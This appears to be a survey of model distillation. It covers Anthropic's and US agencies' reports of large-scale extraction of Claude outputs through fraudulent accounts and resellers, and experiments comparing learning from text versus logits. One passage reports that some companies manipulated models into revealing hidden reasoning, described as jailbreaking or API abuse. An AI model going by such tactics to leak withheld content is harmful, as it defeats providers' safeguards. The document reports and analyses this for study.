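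Another argument is that copying an ability costs less than developing it. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* claims that a developer can cheaply reproduce most or all of a model's performance by training a weaker model to imitate its outputs. The saving is greatest for abilities that came from reinforcement learning, especially if the student starts from the teacher's own base model, as in Thinking Machines Lab's experiment. A closed company's rivals do not have its base model. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* (2026) that reinforcement learning is increasingly what keeps a company ahead, and that distillation lets others extract the results.

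Anthropic's disclosures are the main evidence that rivals run extraction campaigns, meaning large-scale, unauthorised efforts to collect a closed model's outputs for training. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed three campaigns that totalled over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for the rest. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the company moved nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

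Anthropic concluded that the three companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It said the progress therefore did not show that US limits on chip exports, which Anthropic supports, had failed. Klein called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" but said that Anthropic could not measure them precisely.

The numbers in Anthropic's September report were much larger.

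| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

These add up to about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February figure. The figures cover different periods, and better detection may explain part of the rise. Anthropic also accuses MiniMax and SenseTime of training on exchanges that resellers had recorded, but gives no count for either.

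Not every exchange became a training example. Zhipu used most of its requests to have Claude clean up reasoning text that Zhipu had already collected. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept exchanges for training. Even so, if the average exchange contained 5,000 tokens of output, 190 million exchanges would total 950 billion tokens, close to Patel's guess of a trillion. Anthropic says its research found that fewer exchanges than these can produce significant gains, and that the gains can extend to subjects, such as biology, that the exchanges hardly mention.

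The copiers do not rely on reasoning traces alone. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a letter that OpenAI sent to a US congressional committee in February. In it, OpenAI wrote that Chinese developers had "moved beyond" extracting reasoning and were combining model-written data, large-scale cleaning and training on preferences. According to Anthropic, Zhipu and Xiaomi both had Claude judge answers as well as write them.

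The US government went further than the companies. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* that such campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies infer the central role of copying from the campaigns' scale and sophistication. They also list which models each company copied, including Claude Fable 5 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that Moonshot had denied in July that K3 was a product of distillation.

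Blocking the copiers may be impossible without blocking customers too. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Tom Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that serves Chinese students, professors and programmers as well as AI companies. Its sellers supply foreign phone numbers and false identities, and will recruit people in low-income countries to pass identity checks in person. Users can pay 70% to 90% less than the official price, partly because the resellers record conversations and sell them as training data. Uren expects this market to adapt to anything short of an outright ban. He writes that US export controls on Claude Fable and Mythos, since lifted, probably did stop the copying, but only because they kept nearly everyone from using the models.

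Some people who think copying works doubt that it can put the copier ahead. The think tank CNAS (2026) expects it to help China's AI industry remain "an even faster follower". ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has reportedly banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a Chinese news outlet paraphrased him as saying that distillation only replicates what Claude can already do, so it could keep narrowing the gap but would hardly let ByteDance pull ahead. Another outlet reported that he wanted to avoid angering the White House.

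Anthropic and OpenAI hold parts of both positions. They hide their models' reasoning because they believe this makes copying harder, but they also warn that rivals are already copying at scale. These beliefs are consistent if the copiers got around the protection, as Anthropic says several did. They are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that Chinese developers have moved on to other methods. Besides hiding the reasoning, both companies look for suspicious patterns of use and ban accounts.

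### Copying matters less than either side thinks

Beren Millidge works at Zyphra, an AI company that trains on other models' outputs. In a June 2026 blog post, he rejected the claim that Chinese progress would stop or slow substantially without access to American models. He and Lambert both place distillation near the start of a model's further training, where it gives the student a first grasp of how to reason through a problem. They think most of the improvement comes later, from reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts.

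Millidge accepts that copied examples are an easy way to get the early successes that reinforcement learning needs, but a developer can do without them. Suppose a model solves a type of problem only 2% of the time. If it attempts one such problem 64 times, there is a 73% chance that at least one attempt succeeds. The developer can fine-tune the model on the successful attempts and repeat the process, which takes more computing power but no teacher. Millidge points out that DeepSeek's original R1 paper describes a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a base model. The method worked, though it was less efficient and the result was slightly odd.

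He thinks the harder problems are in reinforcement learning, which needs accurate checks on results and a wide variety of environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, that are hard to cheat. He argues that a developer has to build these itself and that copied reasoning is no substitute. The September disclosures complicate this argument, since Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help develop its environments and that Zhipu had Claude write tasks and implement tests. A closed model can therefore contribute to reinforcement learning without serving as a teacher in the usual sense.

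Environments are also for sale. According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* (November 2026), American data companies sell Chinese AI developers roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data, including some environments. An environment might be a clone of PowerPoint with a rubric for grading slides that professional designers helped write. ChinaTalk attributes all of Claude Opus 5.5's improvement over Opus 5 to training after the base model was complete, and considers reinforcement learning especially important at that stage. If that is right, a Chinese developer can buy much of what it needs for that kind of improvement without copying another model's answers.

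Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important. Before developers scaled up reinforcement learning, fine-tuning accounted for much more of the improvement over a base model, so the teacher's answers mattered more. He thinks they are still useful when a developer enters a new field. For example, American models are far ahead on CritPt, a physics benchmark, and a rival could collect some problems and a leading model's solutions for a first round of fine-tuning. The student would then need a long process of data filtering and reinforcement learning to come close to models such as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

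The strongest model is often not the best teacher. Lambert reports that the developers of OpenThoughts and Olmo, two projects that publish their training data, had great difficulty switching to stronger teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often worked best. A company that kept its best model entirely private might therefore hinder its rivals less than it expects, since they could use open-weight models as teachers.

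One estimate falls between these positions. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* (Hindustan Times, October 2026) reports that researchers put Chinese models about three to six months behind the best American ones. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, in Washington, estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. On those figures, copying would save Chinese developers somewhat less than three to six months, which is a considerable advantage in such a fast-moving field but would account for only part of China's progress.

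### The quarrel over "distillation attack"

Lambert also objects to the companies' phrase "distillation attacks", which he called a "horrible term" in Interconnects because it ties an ordinary training method to the misconduct of a few companies. Nvidia's Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models, and the Olmo models, which Lambert helped build, learned from a mix of open and closed ones. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk answered "Partly."

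Lambert thinks the abuse lies in how some Chinese companies gained access. They used false identities or manipulated models into outputting reasoning that the provider meant to hide. He would call this jailbreaking or API abuse. He fears that laws against "distillation" could make it risky to use Chinese open-weight models in the United States, which would hurt American academics and small companies most.

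Anthropic and the US agencies also describe distillation as a legitimate technique. By September, Anthropic was using the term "illicit distillation" for a covert, industrial-scale campaign to replicate a model's capabilities without authorisation. OpenAI uses "adversarial distillation" for any systematic and unauthorised use of a model's outputs to train another. The definitions differ on whether they cover a company that pays for an account under its own name and trains a rival model on the answers. OpenAI's probably does, because its terms of service forbid this use, but Anthropic's does not if the company acts openly. Lambert calls such cases a grey area that providers have mostly tolerated.

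Some critics question whether the American companies are in a position to complain. Computer Weekly points out that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of pirated books. Millidge argues that Western developers also distil, but from people, by paying data companies billions of dollars for experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Those experts agree to the work and are paid for it, unlike the writers whose books were pirated.

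### Where the views part

The views differ partly on how much worse a student performs when it learns from text instead of logits. If the difference is small, hiding a model's probabilities gives its provider little protection.

The sources also disagree about what the student gains. The US agencies and Klein believe that it acquires abilities that took its teacher's developer years of expensive training, whereas Lambert and Millidge think that it mostly gets a quicker start. Both sides appeal to the growth of reinforcement learning, which, according to Hindustan Times, now takes up more than half of American developers' computing power, up from a twentieth in early 2024. Klein thinks this growth makes a model's outputs more valuable to copy, while Millidge thinks it leaves the student more to learn from its own attempts.

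The last question is whether a provider can withhold enough to hinder a rival while still giving customers the answers, explanations and tool use they pay for.

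## How much is lost when only text is visible

A provider that hides its model's probabilities makes copying the model less efficient. But with enough of the model's text, a student would still reach the same result, because training on sampled tokens moves it towards the same distribution as training on the full probabilities.

### Why text and logits have the same optimum

Suppose the teacher draws token a, and the student trains on it as a hard label. If the student's logits are zᵢ, the loss is

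L = −log pₐ = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − zₐ

The derivative of the first term with respect to zᵢ is pᵢ. The second term subtracts 1 for the drawn token and nothing for the others, so

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

where y is a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the drawn token and a 0 for every other. The teacher draws token i with probability qᵢ, so the average of yᵢ over many draws is qᵢ, and the average gradient is pᵢ − qᵢ. This is exactly the gradient of classic distillation at a temperature of 1.

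The teacher gave four classes probabilities of 0.718, 0.264, 0.013 and 0.005 for the untidy handwritten 2. Suppose those classes are tokens, and the student starts by giving each a probability of 0.25.

| Token | Teacher's probability | Gradient if the teacher draws token 1 | Gradient if it draws token 2 | Average over all draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.718 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −0.468 |
| 2 | 0.264 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.014 |
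| 3 | 0.013 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.237 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.245 |

Training moves each of the student's logits opposite to its gradient. When the teacher draws token 1, the other three logits all fall by the same amount, although the teacher gives token 2 about 50 times the probability of token 4. That difference shows up in the student's logits only over many draws.

Token 4 turns up about once in 200 draws, so there is a 61% chance that it won't appear in 100 draws. Common tokens are easier to estimate. After 100 draws, the observed share of token 2 will typically be within about 0.04 of the true 0.264, since the standard error is √(0.264 × 0.736 / 100), or 0.044. Halving that error takes four times as many draws.

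Developers usually collect one answer to each of many different questions and rarely sample the same token a hundred times, so they get one draw at each position. This can still work because the student uses the same weights at every position, so random variation in individual draws partly cancels out across similar positions. How much text this takes has to be found by experiment. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, point out that the equivalence holds only for the average over unlimited data. With limited data and a limited student, the two kinds of training can produce different models.

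### Where the equality fails

The calculation assumes that the teacher writes at a temperature of 1, but developers often choose a different setting. At a temperature of 0.5, the teacher would draw tokens 1 and 2 with probabilities of 0.881 and 0.119, and the other two almost never. With greedy decoding it would always pick token 1, so no number of answers would reveal that token 2 was a serious alternative. Shirgaonkar, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation Using Frontier Open-Source LLMs*, generated their training text this way, at a temperature of 0, to make their results repeatable. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) uses nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens that together reach a set share of the probability. With a share of 95%, only tokens 1 and 2 would remain, with their probabilities scaled up to 0.731 and 0.269.

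Distorting the target can improve it, as filtering out wrong answers shows. Shirgaonkar and colleagues improved it another way, by giving the teacher, Llama 3.1 405B, long, detailed prompts and training students to produce the same answers from short ones. On some datasets, students with 8 and 70 billion parameters matched or beat the accuracy the teacher reached without worked examples in its prompt.

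Hidden reasoning is a more serious obstacle. If a teacher works through Euclid's algorithm in hidden text and the customer sees only "21", the average gradient still moves the student toward the teacher's distribution over visible answers. But the student has to produce 21 at once, with no written steps to build on. The customer lacks those steps as well as the probabilities, and collecting more answers does not directly supply them.

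Having only text also limits the choice of loss, which matters when the student is too small to match its teacher. Whatever the student's size, the average gradient from text is the same as the one from logits, but only for forward KL. If a student can match its teacher exactly, forward KL, reverse KL and high-temperature soft targets all have the same optimum. A smaller student can only approximate its teacher, and each loss leads to a different approximation. A developer with the logits can choose the loss that suits the student, while one with only the text has to accept forward KL or find a way around it.

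### How many draws a student needs

Several distillation methods save storage by keeping only the teacher's most likely tokens at each position, as *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) notes. In *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025), Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues instead kept tokens drawn at random from the teacher's distribution.

The 300-million-parameter student learned from a 3-billion-parameter teacher on 10 billion tokens of existing text. The loss below measures how well the student predicts ordinary text, and lower is better.

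| What the student learned from | Distinct tokens kept per position | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The text alone, with no teacher | none | 2.81 |
| The teacher's most likely tokens | 12 | 2.87 |
| The teacher's most likely tokens | 50 | 2.80 |
| The teacher's most likely tokens | 300 | 2.76 |
| Random draws from the teacher | 2.4 on average | 2.77 |
| Random draws from the teacher | 12.1 on average | 2.75 |
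| The teacher's full distribution | all | 2.75 |

The student did worse with only the 12 most likely tokens than with no teacher. Training treats every missing token as impossible and scales up the rest, as in the nucleus sampling example, so the student becomes overconfident. With about 12 random tokens, the student did as well as with the full distribution. Anshumann and colleagues also measured the angle between each method's gradient and that of full distillation, which was 58 degrees for the 12 most likely tokens and 4 degrees for 12 random ones.

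This is good evidence that the equality holds in practice as well as in theory. Even 2.4 distinct tokens per position gave roughly two thirds of the benefit. But the student got several draws at every position of the same text, while a customer of a closed model normally gets one draw per position and has to pay for another request to get a second.

A customer who still receives 20 log-probabilities per position can assign all the leftover probability to the token that actually came next in the text. When Anshumann and colleagues did this, the 20 most likely tokens gave 73% of the benefit of the full distribution. So a provider that returns even a short list gives away much of the benefit of the full logits, at least for text that its own model writes.

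More data also reduced the advantage. After 100 billion tokens of training, the loss was 2.48 with or without a teacher, although students with a teacher still scored 1.2 points higher on average on tests of language understanding. The student without a teacher learned from ordinary text, so this does not show how training on text generated by the teacher would compare.

### Logits and text compared directly

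Researchers often describe full probabilities as the richer signal, as *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) does, but few isolate the effect of the extra detail. Shirgaonkar and colleagues write that hard labels often fall short of soft ones, but they trained only on text. *Logits-Based Finetuning* (2025) reports an average accuracy gain across nine benchmarks of 7.28% over supervised fine-tuning. Its method combines the teacher's logits with ground-truth labels, so the gain may not come from the probabilities alone. In Kim and Rush's translation experiments, student models mostly did better with the teacher's sentences than with its probabilities, but the two groups trained on different text.

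In a cleaner comparison, Wang and colleagues had each teacher answer about 66,000 prompts for general reasoning, 50,000 for mathematics and 157,000 for code. One student trained on the tokens of these answers, another on the teacher's full distribution at the same positions, and a third on a mixture of the two. The scores are percentages averaged over several benchmarks.

| Teacher and student | Text only | Full distribution | Best mixture |
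|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 to 1 billion parameters, reasoning | 16.4 | 23.3 | 26.3 |
| Qwen, 7 to 3 billion, reasoning | 52.5 | 51.9 | 55.2 |
| Qwen-Math, 7 to 1.5 billion, mathematics | 52.4 | 53.5 | 55.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 to 1.3 billion, code | 44.7 | 46.8 | 47.9 |

In three of the four cases, students trained on text scored within about two points of those trained on full probabilities, and the Qwen student did slightly better with text. The Llama student, however, gained nearly seven points from the probabilities. When trained on text alone, it scored 22.5% and 24.0% on two four-option multiple-choice tests, where random guessing would get 25%. It may have had trouble giving its answers in the required form, which would make the gap a poor measure of lost knowledge. The Llama student is also the smallest of the four relative to its teacher, so the result fits the idea that probabilities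 matter most when the student is far behind.

Combining soft targets with hard labels worked better than using either alone. Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of position in a text. At a "bridge", only one token is correct, such as 147 after "1071 = 2 × 462 +", where any other number would spoil the rest of the calculation. At a "garden", several tokens are acceptable, such as "great" or "excellent" in a compliment. Soft targets preserve the variety at gardens, but they can leave the student with too much probability on wrong tokens at bridges. Hard labels make the student more decisive, which helps at bridges but needlessly narrows its choices at gardens.

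The measurements support this explanation. Adding hard labels made the student match the teacher less closely on text the teacher had written. But the student's predictions deteriorated less when it continued its own text, and this improvement outweighed the poorer match.

An outsider who sees only the text cannot use the mixture, so the difference between the first and last columns is a fair estimate of how much a student loses when the logits are hidden. The difference is about three points for three of the students and ten for the Llama student. This estimate may be slightly too high, because Wang and colleagues tried several mixtures and the table shows the best. Their students had at most 3 billion parameters, while the companies accused of copying Claude train models at least a hundred times as large.

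### Getting more out of the same text

An outsider can also do better than plain fine-tuning. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) cites hidden logits as a reason to develop methods that need only samples. One such method is generative adversarial distillation, which Ye, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft Research introduced in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025). It lets a student practise on its own answers without the teacher judging them.

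The method adds a discriminator, which learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. Like a preference model, it starts as a copy of the student and gives each answer a single score. If y is the teacher's answer to a prompt, ŷ is the student's and D is the score, the discriminator trains to minimise

L = −log σ(D(y) − D(ŷ))

where σ is the same function as in DPO. This is the Bradley–Terry loss used for preference models, with the teacher's answer as the winner every time.

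The student trains against the discriminator, learning to write answers that score highly. It writes eight answers to each prompt, and reinforcement learning makes those with above-average scores more likely. The discriminator then trains on these eight answers, each paired with the teacher's, to spot the remaining differences. Before this stage, both models go through the data once, and the student trains on the teacher's answers in the ordinary way. The method works less well without this preparation, because the discriminator can tell the student's answers from the teacher's too easily or gives the student too little guidance.

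The discriminator has to keep training. When Ye and colleagues froze it, the student learned to exploit it after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. This did not happen over thousands of steps when the discriminator kept training.

Researchers collected answers from GPT-5-Chat, a closed OpenAI model, to 200,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o then judged answers to 500 new prompts of the same kind, and GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7. An open Qwen model with 14 billion parameters scored 50.0 before this training, 50.6 after fine-tuning on GPT-5-Chat's answers and 52.1 after adversarial distillation.

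Both trained versions learned from the same text, and the discriminator never queried the teacher, so the additional gain came from making better use of the answers. In a toy experiment, Ye and colleagues used a teacher whose distribution had several peaks and a student that could represent only one. Fine-tuning spread the student's probability over everything the teacher might produce, while the adversarial method concentrated it on a part that the student could reproduce well. Minimizing reverse KL has a similar effect but normally requires the teacher's probabilities.

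### What a GPT-4o score shows

In this test, GPT-4o first writes its own answer to the prompt. It then rates that answer and the student's from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. As *SODA* explains, if S is the student's rating and R is GPT-4o's own, the score is

100 × S / (S + R)

averaged over all prompts, so 50 means parity with GPT-4o.

This formula compresses differences. If GPT-4o gave its own answers an 8 on average, a score of 50.0 would correspond to a rating of about 8.0 for the student, 50.6 to 8.2, 51.7 to 8.6 and 52.1 to 8.7. The untrained student and GPT-5-Chat would then be only about half a point apart out of ten. On another set of 80 questions, the untrained student scored 50.0 and GPT-5-Chat 49.9. If an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model already equals the teacher on a test, that test cannot show that a student has acquired the teacher's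 abilities.

Answer length may also have affected the scores. The adversarially trained student's answers averaged 439 tokens, compared with 329 for the teacher and 319 for the fine-tuned student, and the judge was asked to reward detail. Ye and colleagues also chose the version of each student with the highest GPT-4o score, provided its answers were not too long, which favours whatever traits GPT-4o tends to score highly.

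The scores show that students trained with this method write better answers to everyday chat requests than students trained with plain fine-tuning. In nearly all the comparisons with untrained and fine-tuned versions, human evaluators also preferred the adversarially trained students more than half the time. They preferred the other model less than 30% of the time. But the evaluators did not compare the students with GPT-5-Chat, and neither the scores nor the human evaluation covered difficult mathematics, programming or long agent tasks.

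The experiment also doesn't measure how much a student loses without logits, because nobody outside OpenAI could train a comparison student on GPT-5-Chat's probabilities. Ye and colleagues ran another test with an open Qwen teacher and Llama students, but the two model families have different tokenizers, so that test had no student trained on logits either.

### SODA

SODA reaches similar scores with much less work. The developer first has the untrained student answer every prompt once. The developer then briefly fine-tunes the student on the teacher's answers and trains it with DPO on pairs in which the teacher's answer is preferred and the student's original answer is rejected. No model has to judge the pairs, because the method assumes that the teacher's answer is always better.

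| Student | Untrained | Fine-tuned on text | Adversarial | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 51.8 |

GPT-4o scored students trained with each method, using the same teacher and the same chat prompts. SODA matched or beat adversarial distillation in 15 of 16 comparisons across four sets of prompts. Training the 7-billion-parameter student took about 4 hours on eight processors, compared with 40 hours for adversarial distillation. *SODA* takes the adversarial scores from Ye and colleagues' paper instead of repeating their training, so small differences may not mean much. The 8-billion-parameter Llama student also scored slightly higher than its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, which is better evidence of the test's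 limits than of the student's ability.

The rejected answers work best when they come from the student. When they came from a different model, the scores of two students fell by about one point, and when they were deliberately poor answers from GPT-4o-mini, the scores fell by 1.5 to 2 points. Another model's mistakes are less useful because the student might never have made them. Replacing the rejected answers with new ones from the partly trained student also lowered the scores, by up to 1.7 points. By then the student's answers were closer to the teacher's, and the contrast between them was less informative.

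The method is likely to stop working for large students. *SODA* acknowledges that a student with perhaps 72 billion parameters or more may answer as well as the teacher, and training would then penalise good answers. Companies that want to catch up with the best closed models have students of at least that size. They could use a judge to remove pairs where the student's answer is as good as the teacher's, but would lose some of the method's simplicity.

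### Can anyone tell the student from the teacher?

Another way to measure what a student has missed is to test whether its answers give it away. Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, adapts a game from cryptography. A hidden coin toss decides whether the teacher or the student will answer. An adversary sends up to q prompts, reads the answers and guesses which model wrote them. Its advantage is

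|P(correct guess) − ½|

which is 0 for pure guessing and 0.5 for an adversary that is always right. A student counts as indistinguishable to within ε if no adversary of a given type, with at most q prompts and a limited amount of computation, has an advantage greater than ε. So the claim always depends on who is looking and what they may ask.

Hasan's main test used a Qwen teacher with 3 billion parameters and a student with 0.5 billion. The student trained on the teacher's answers to 4,000 prompts in ten categories, including reasoning, code, summaries and requests with conflicting instructions. On 1,000 new prompts, the average similarity in meaning between the student's and teacher's answers rose from 0.788 to 0.862, where 1 means identical.

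A Llama model was then given both answers to each prompt and tried to pick the teacher's. Hasan presented every pair in both orders and counted only the pairs on which the model made the same choice twice. It chose correctly on 65.8% of those pairs before training, an advantage of 0.158 over chance, and on 58.1% after training, an advantage of 0.081. The remaining differences were clearest in formatting, technical questions, code and prompts with typing errors or other noise.

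An adversary can build on an advantage of 0.081 on one pair by asking more questions. If the judge's errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 such pairs would identify the teacher about 95% of the time. However, a small Llama model is a weak judge. A stronger judge might find differences that it missed, and a judge that looks for the teacher's style could be fooled by a student that copies the style but gets the answers wrong.

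In the same study, the returns from more text diminished quickly. Using 500 answers raised the similarity to 0.834, a gain about 60% as large as the gain from 4,000 answers. Each further doubling of the number of answers added about 0.01. Choosing the prompts on which student and teacher differed most did not consistently work better than choosing prompts at random within each category.

### What would settle the question

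Hasan's teachers were open models, so Hasan could have trained a second student on their logits to see whether it was harder to tell apart. Most of this research also lacks this comparison. Studies of black-box methods rarely include a student with access to the probabilities, and studies of classic distillation rarely include the best black-box methods.

A decisive experiment would use a strong open-weight teacher and students of several sizes that share its tokenizer, including one nearly as capable as the teacher. Some students would train on one sampled answer per prompt, some on several, and some with adversarial distillation or SODA. Others would learn from the teacher's full probabilities on the same text, or from its scores on their own attempts. Programs would grade the students on mathematics, code and agent tasks, so that no judge could reward length or style. A separate comparison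 would train students on answers with the reasoning removed, because losing the reasoning is different from losing the probabilities.

The most important step would be to repeat all this with different amounts of text. If the students that learn from text catch up as the dataset grows, as the equal gradients suggest they should, then hiding the logits only multiplies the amount of text a copier needs. If a copier needed three times as much, Patel's guess of $25 million for capturing a leading model would become $75 million, which a large company could still afford.

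The closest thing to an estimate of this loss comes from Thinking Machines Lab. It extrapolated that a student would have needed about 1.6 million more written answers to match its gain from on-policy distillation on 77,000 prompts, a factor of about 20. But on-policy distillation both gave the student the teacher's probabilities and had it practise on its own text. If most of the factor comes from the practice, methods such as SODA could recover part of it without the teacher's probabilities.

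## Whether a student gains ability or only manner

Cheap text from a teacher model is of little use for copying its abilities if the student only learns to sound like it. In 2023 this looked like the usual outcome. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its manner but little of its knowledge or skill.

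### Copying ChatGPT in 2023

Gudibande and colleagues used GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two versions of LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion, as students. The training data was free because people had already posted their conversations with ChatGPT online: about 50,000 dialogues from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers. They varied the amount of training text from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

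About 70 crowdworkers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on benchmarks of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the students did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse, and training them on more data did not help.

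The students had learned ChatGPT's writing style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the LLaMA base model also gave a list 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the student trained on the most data and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for the base model to 98% for that student. In one example, a student's explanation of a machine-learning algorithm had the same layout as ChatGPT's but was entirely wrong. The crowdworkers were not experts, so a confident, well-organised answer could easily mislead them.

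The 2024 version of *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* compared students trained on general conversations with students trained on ChatGPT's answers for one task, and the narrower copying worked better. The scores below are the percentage of factual questions answered correctly and the word overlap with reference summaries.

| Training data | Facts, 7 billion | Facts, 13 billion | Summaries, 7 billion | Summaries, 13 billion |
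|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 | 22.1 | 27.3 |
| General conversations | 10 | 15 | 28.7 | 30.7 |
| ChatGPT's answers for the task | 22 | 27 | 29.2 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT itself | 31 | 31 | 39.9 | 39.9 |

Training on only 6,000 question-and-answer pairs closed 7 points of the larger student's 11-point gap to ChatGPT on factual questions. The student probably did not learn many new facts from so few examples. Gudibande and colleagues think a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to extract knowledge from its earlier training.

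"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" concluded that open developers should build better base models instead of collecting more imitation data, because benchmark scores rose steadily with the size of the base model but not with the amount of ChatGPT text. A company with better pre-training could therefore keep its lead, while one that fine-tuned somebody else's base model on private data would be easier to copy.

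The experiment tested only plain fine-tuning on chat answers. Gudibande and colleagues did not use ChatGPT as a judge, though they acknowledged that doing so might have improved the students. Their data also contained hardly any of the long reasoning that models now write before they answer.

### Students trained on reasoning traces

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, along with six smaller student models. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained the students on 800,000 examples generated with R1 and used no reinforcement learning on them.

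At almost the same time, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out in *s1* how few examples a student needs. They collected 59,029 difficult questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They discarded questions that either of two Qwen models could solve, then picked 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

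The table compares several versions of that Qwen model on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500) and PhD-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

| Model | Added training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 traces from Gemini | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 examples from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
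| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

AIME has 30 problems, so s1 solved 15 where the original model had solved 8. Muennighoff and colleagues then used "budget forcing" to get s1 to solve two more, which raised its score to 56.7%, close to its teacher's 60.0%. In budget forcing, when the model is about to end its reasoning, the program blocks the end marker and adds the word "Wait", which often leads the model to find a mistake.

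A confident tone cannot produce these results, because every AIME answer is a whole number that is either right or wrong. The students improved more on some tests than on others, though. R1's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME, about three times the 9.3% scored by OpenAI's GPT-4o. On the science questions, which demand more factual knowledge, it scored 33.8%, below GPT-4o's 49.9%. Students evidently learn a way of working from traces much more readily than they learn facts, which fits what Gudibande and colleagues found two years earlier.

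Since 2023, the training text had come to include reasoning, and the base models had become far stronger. Both changes probably mattered. When DeepSeek trained different base models on the same 800,000 examples, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 70.0% on AIME, slightly less than a Qwen model half its size. Separating the two effects would require training the LLaMA models of 2023 on modern reasoning traces.

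### A new skill or a latent one

Muennighoff and colleagues suppose that their model had seen a great deal of reasoning during pre-training, and that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples "just activates" the ability to reason rather than teaching it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also concludes from this result that reasoning is latent in the pre-trained weights.

The quality of the examples supports them. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 answers correct, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones to capture the process of reasoning. A student could hardly learn correct mathematics from answers nearly half of which were wrong, but it could learn to write at length, check its steps and start again. The wrong traces may still have contained many sound steps. The choice of questions also mattered, since training on 1,000 picked at random from the pool gave only 36.7%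 on AIME. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, which is one more problem solved than with the selected 1,000.

R1-Zero provides evidence of another kind, because DeepSeek trained it without any copied traces. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the procedure. The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, writes 16 attempts at each question, and a program rewards each attempt for a correct final answer and for the required format. If rᵢ is the reward of one attempt, training weights that attempt by

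Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

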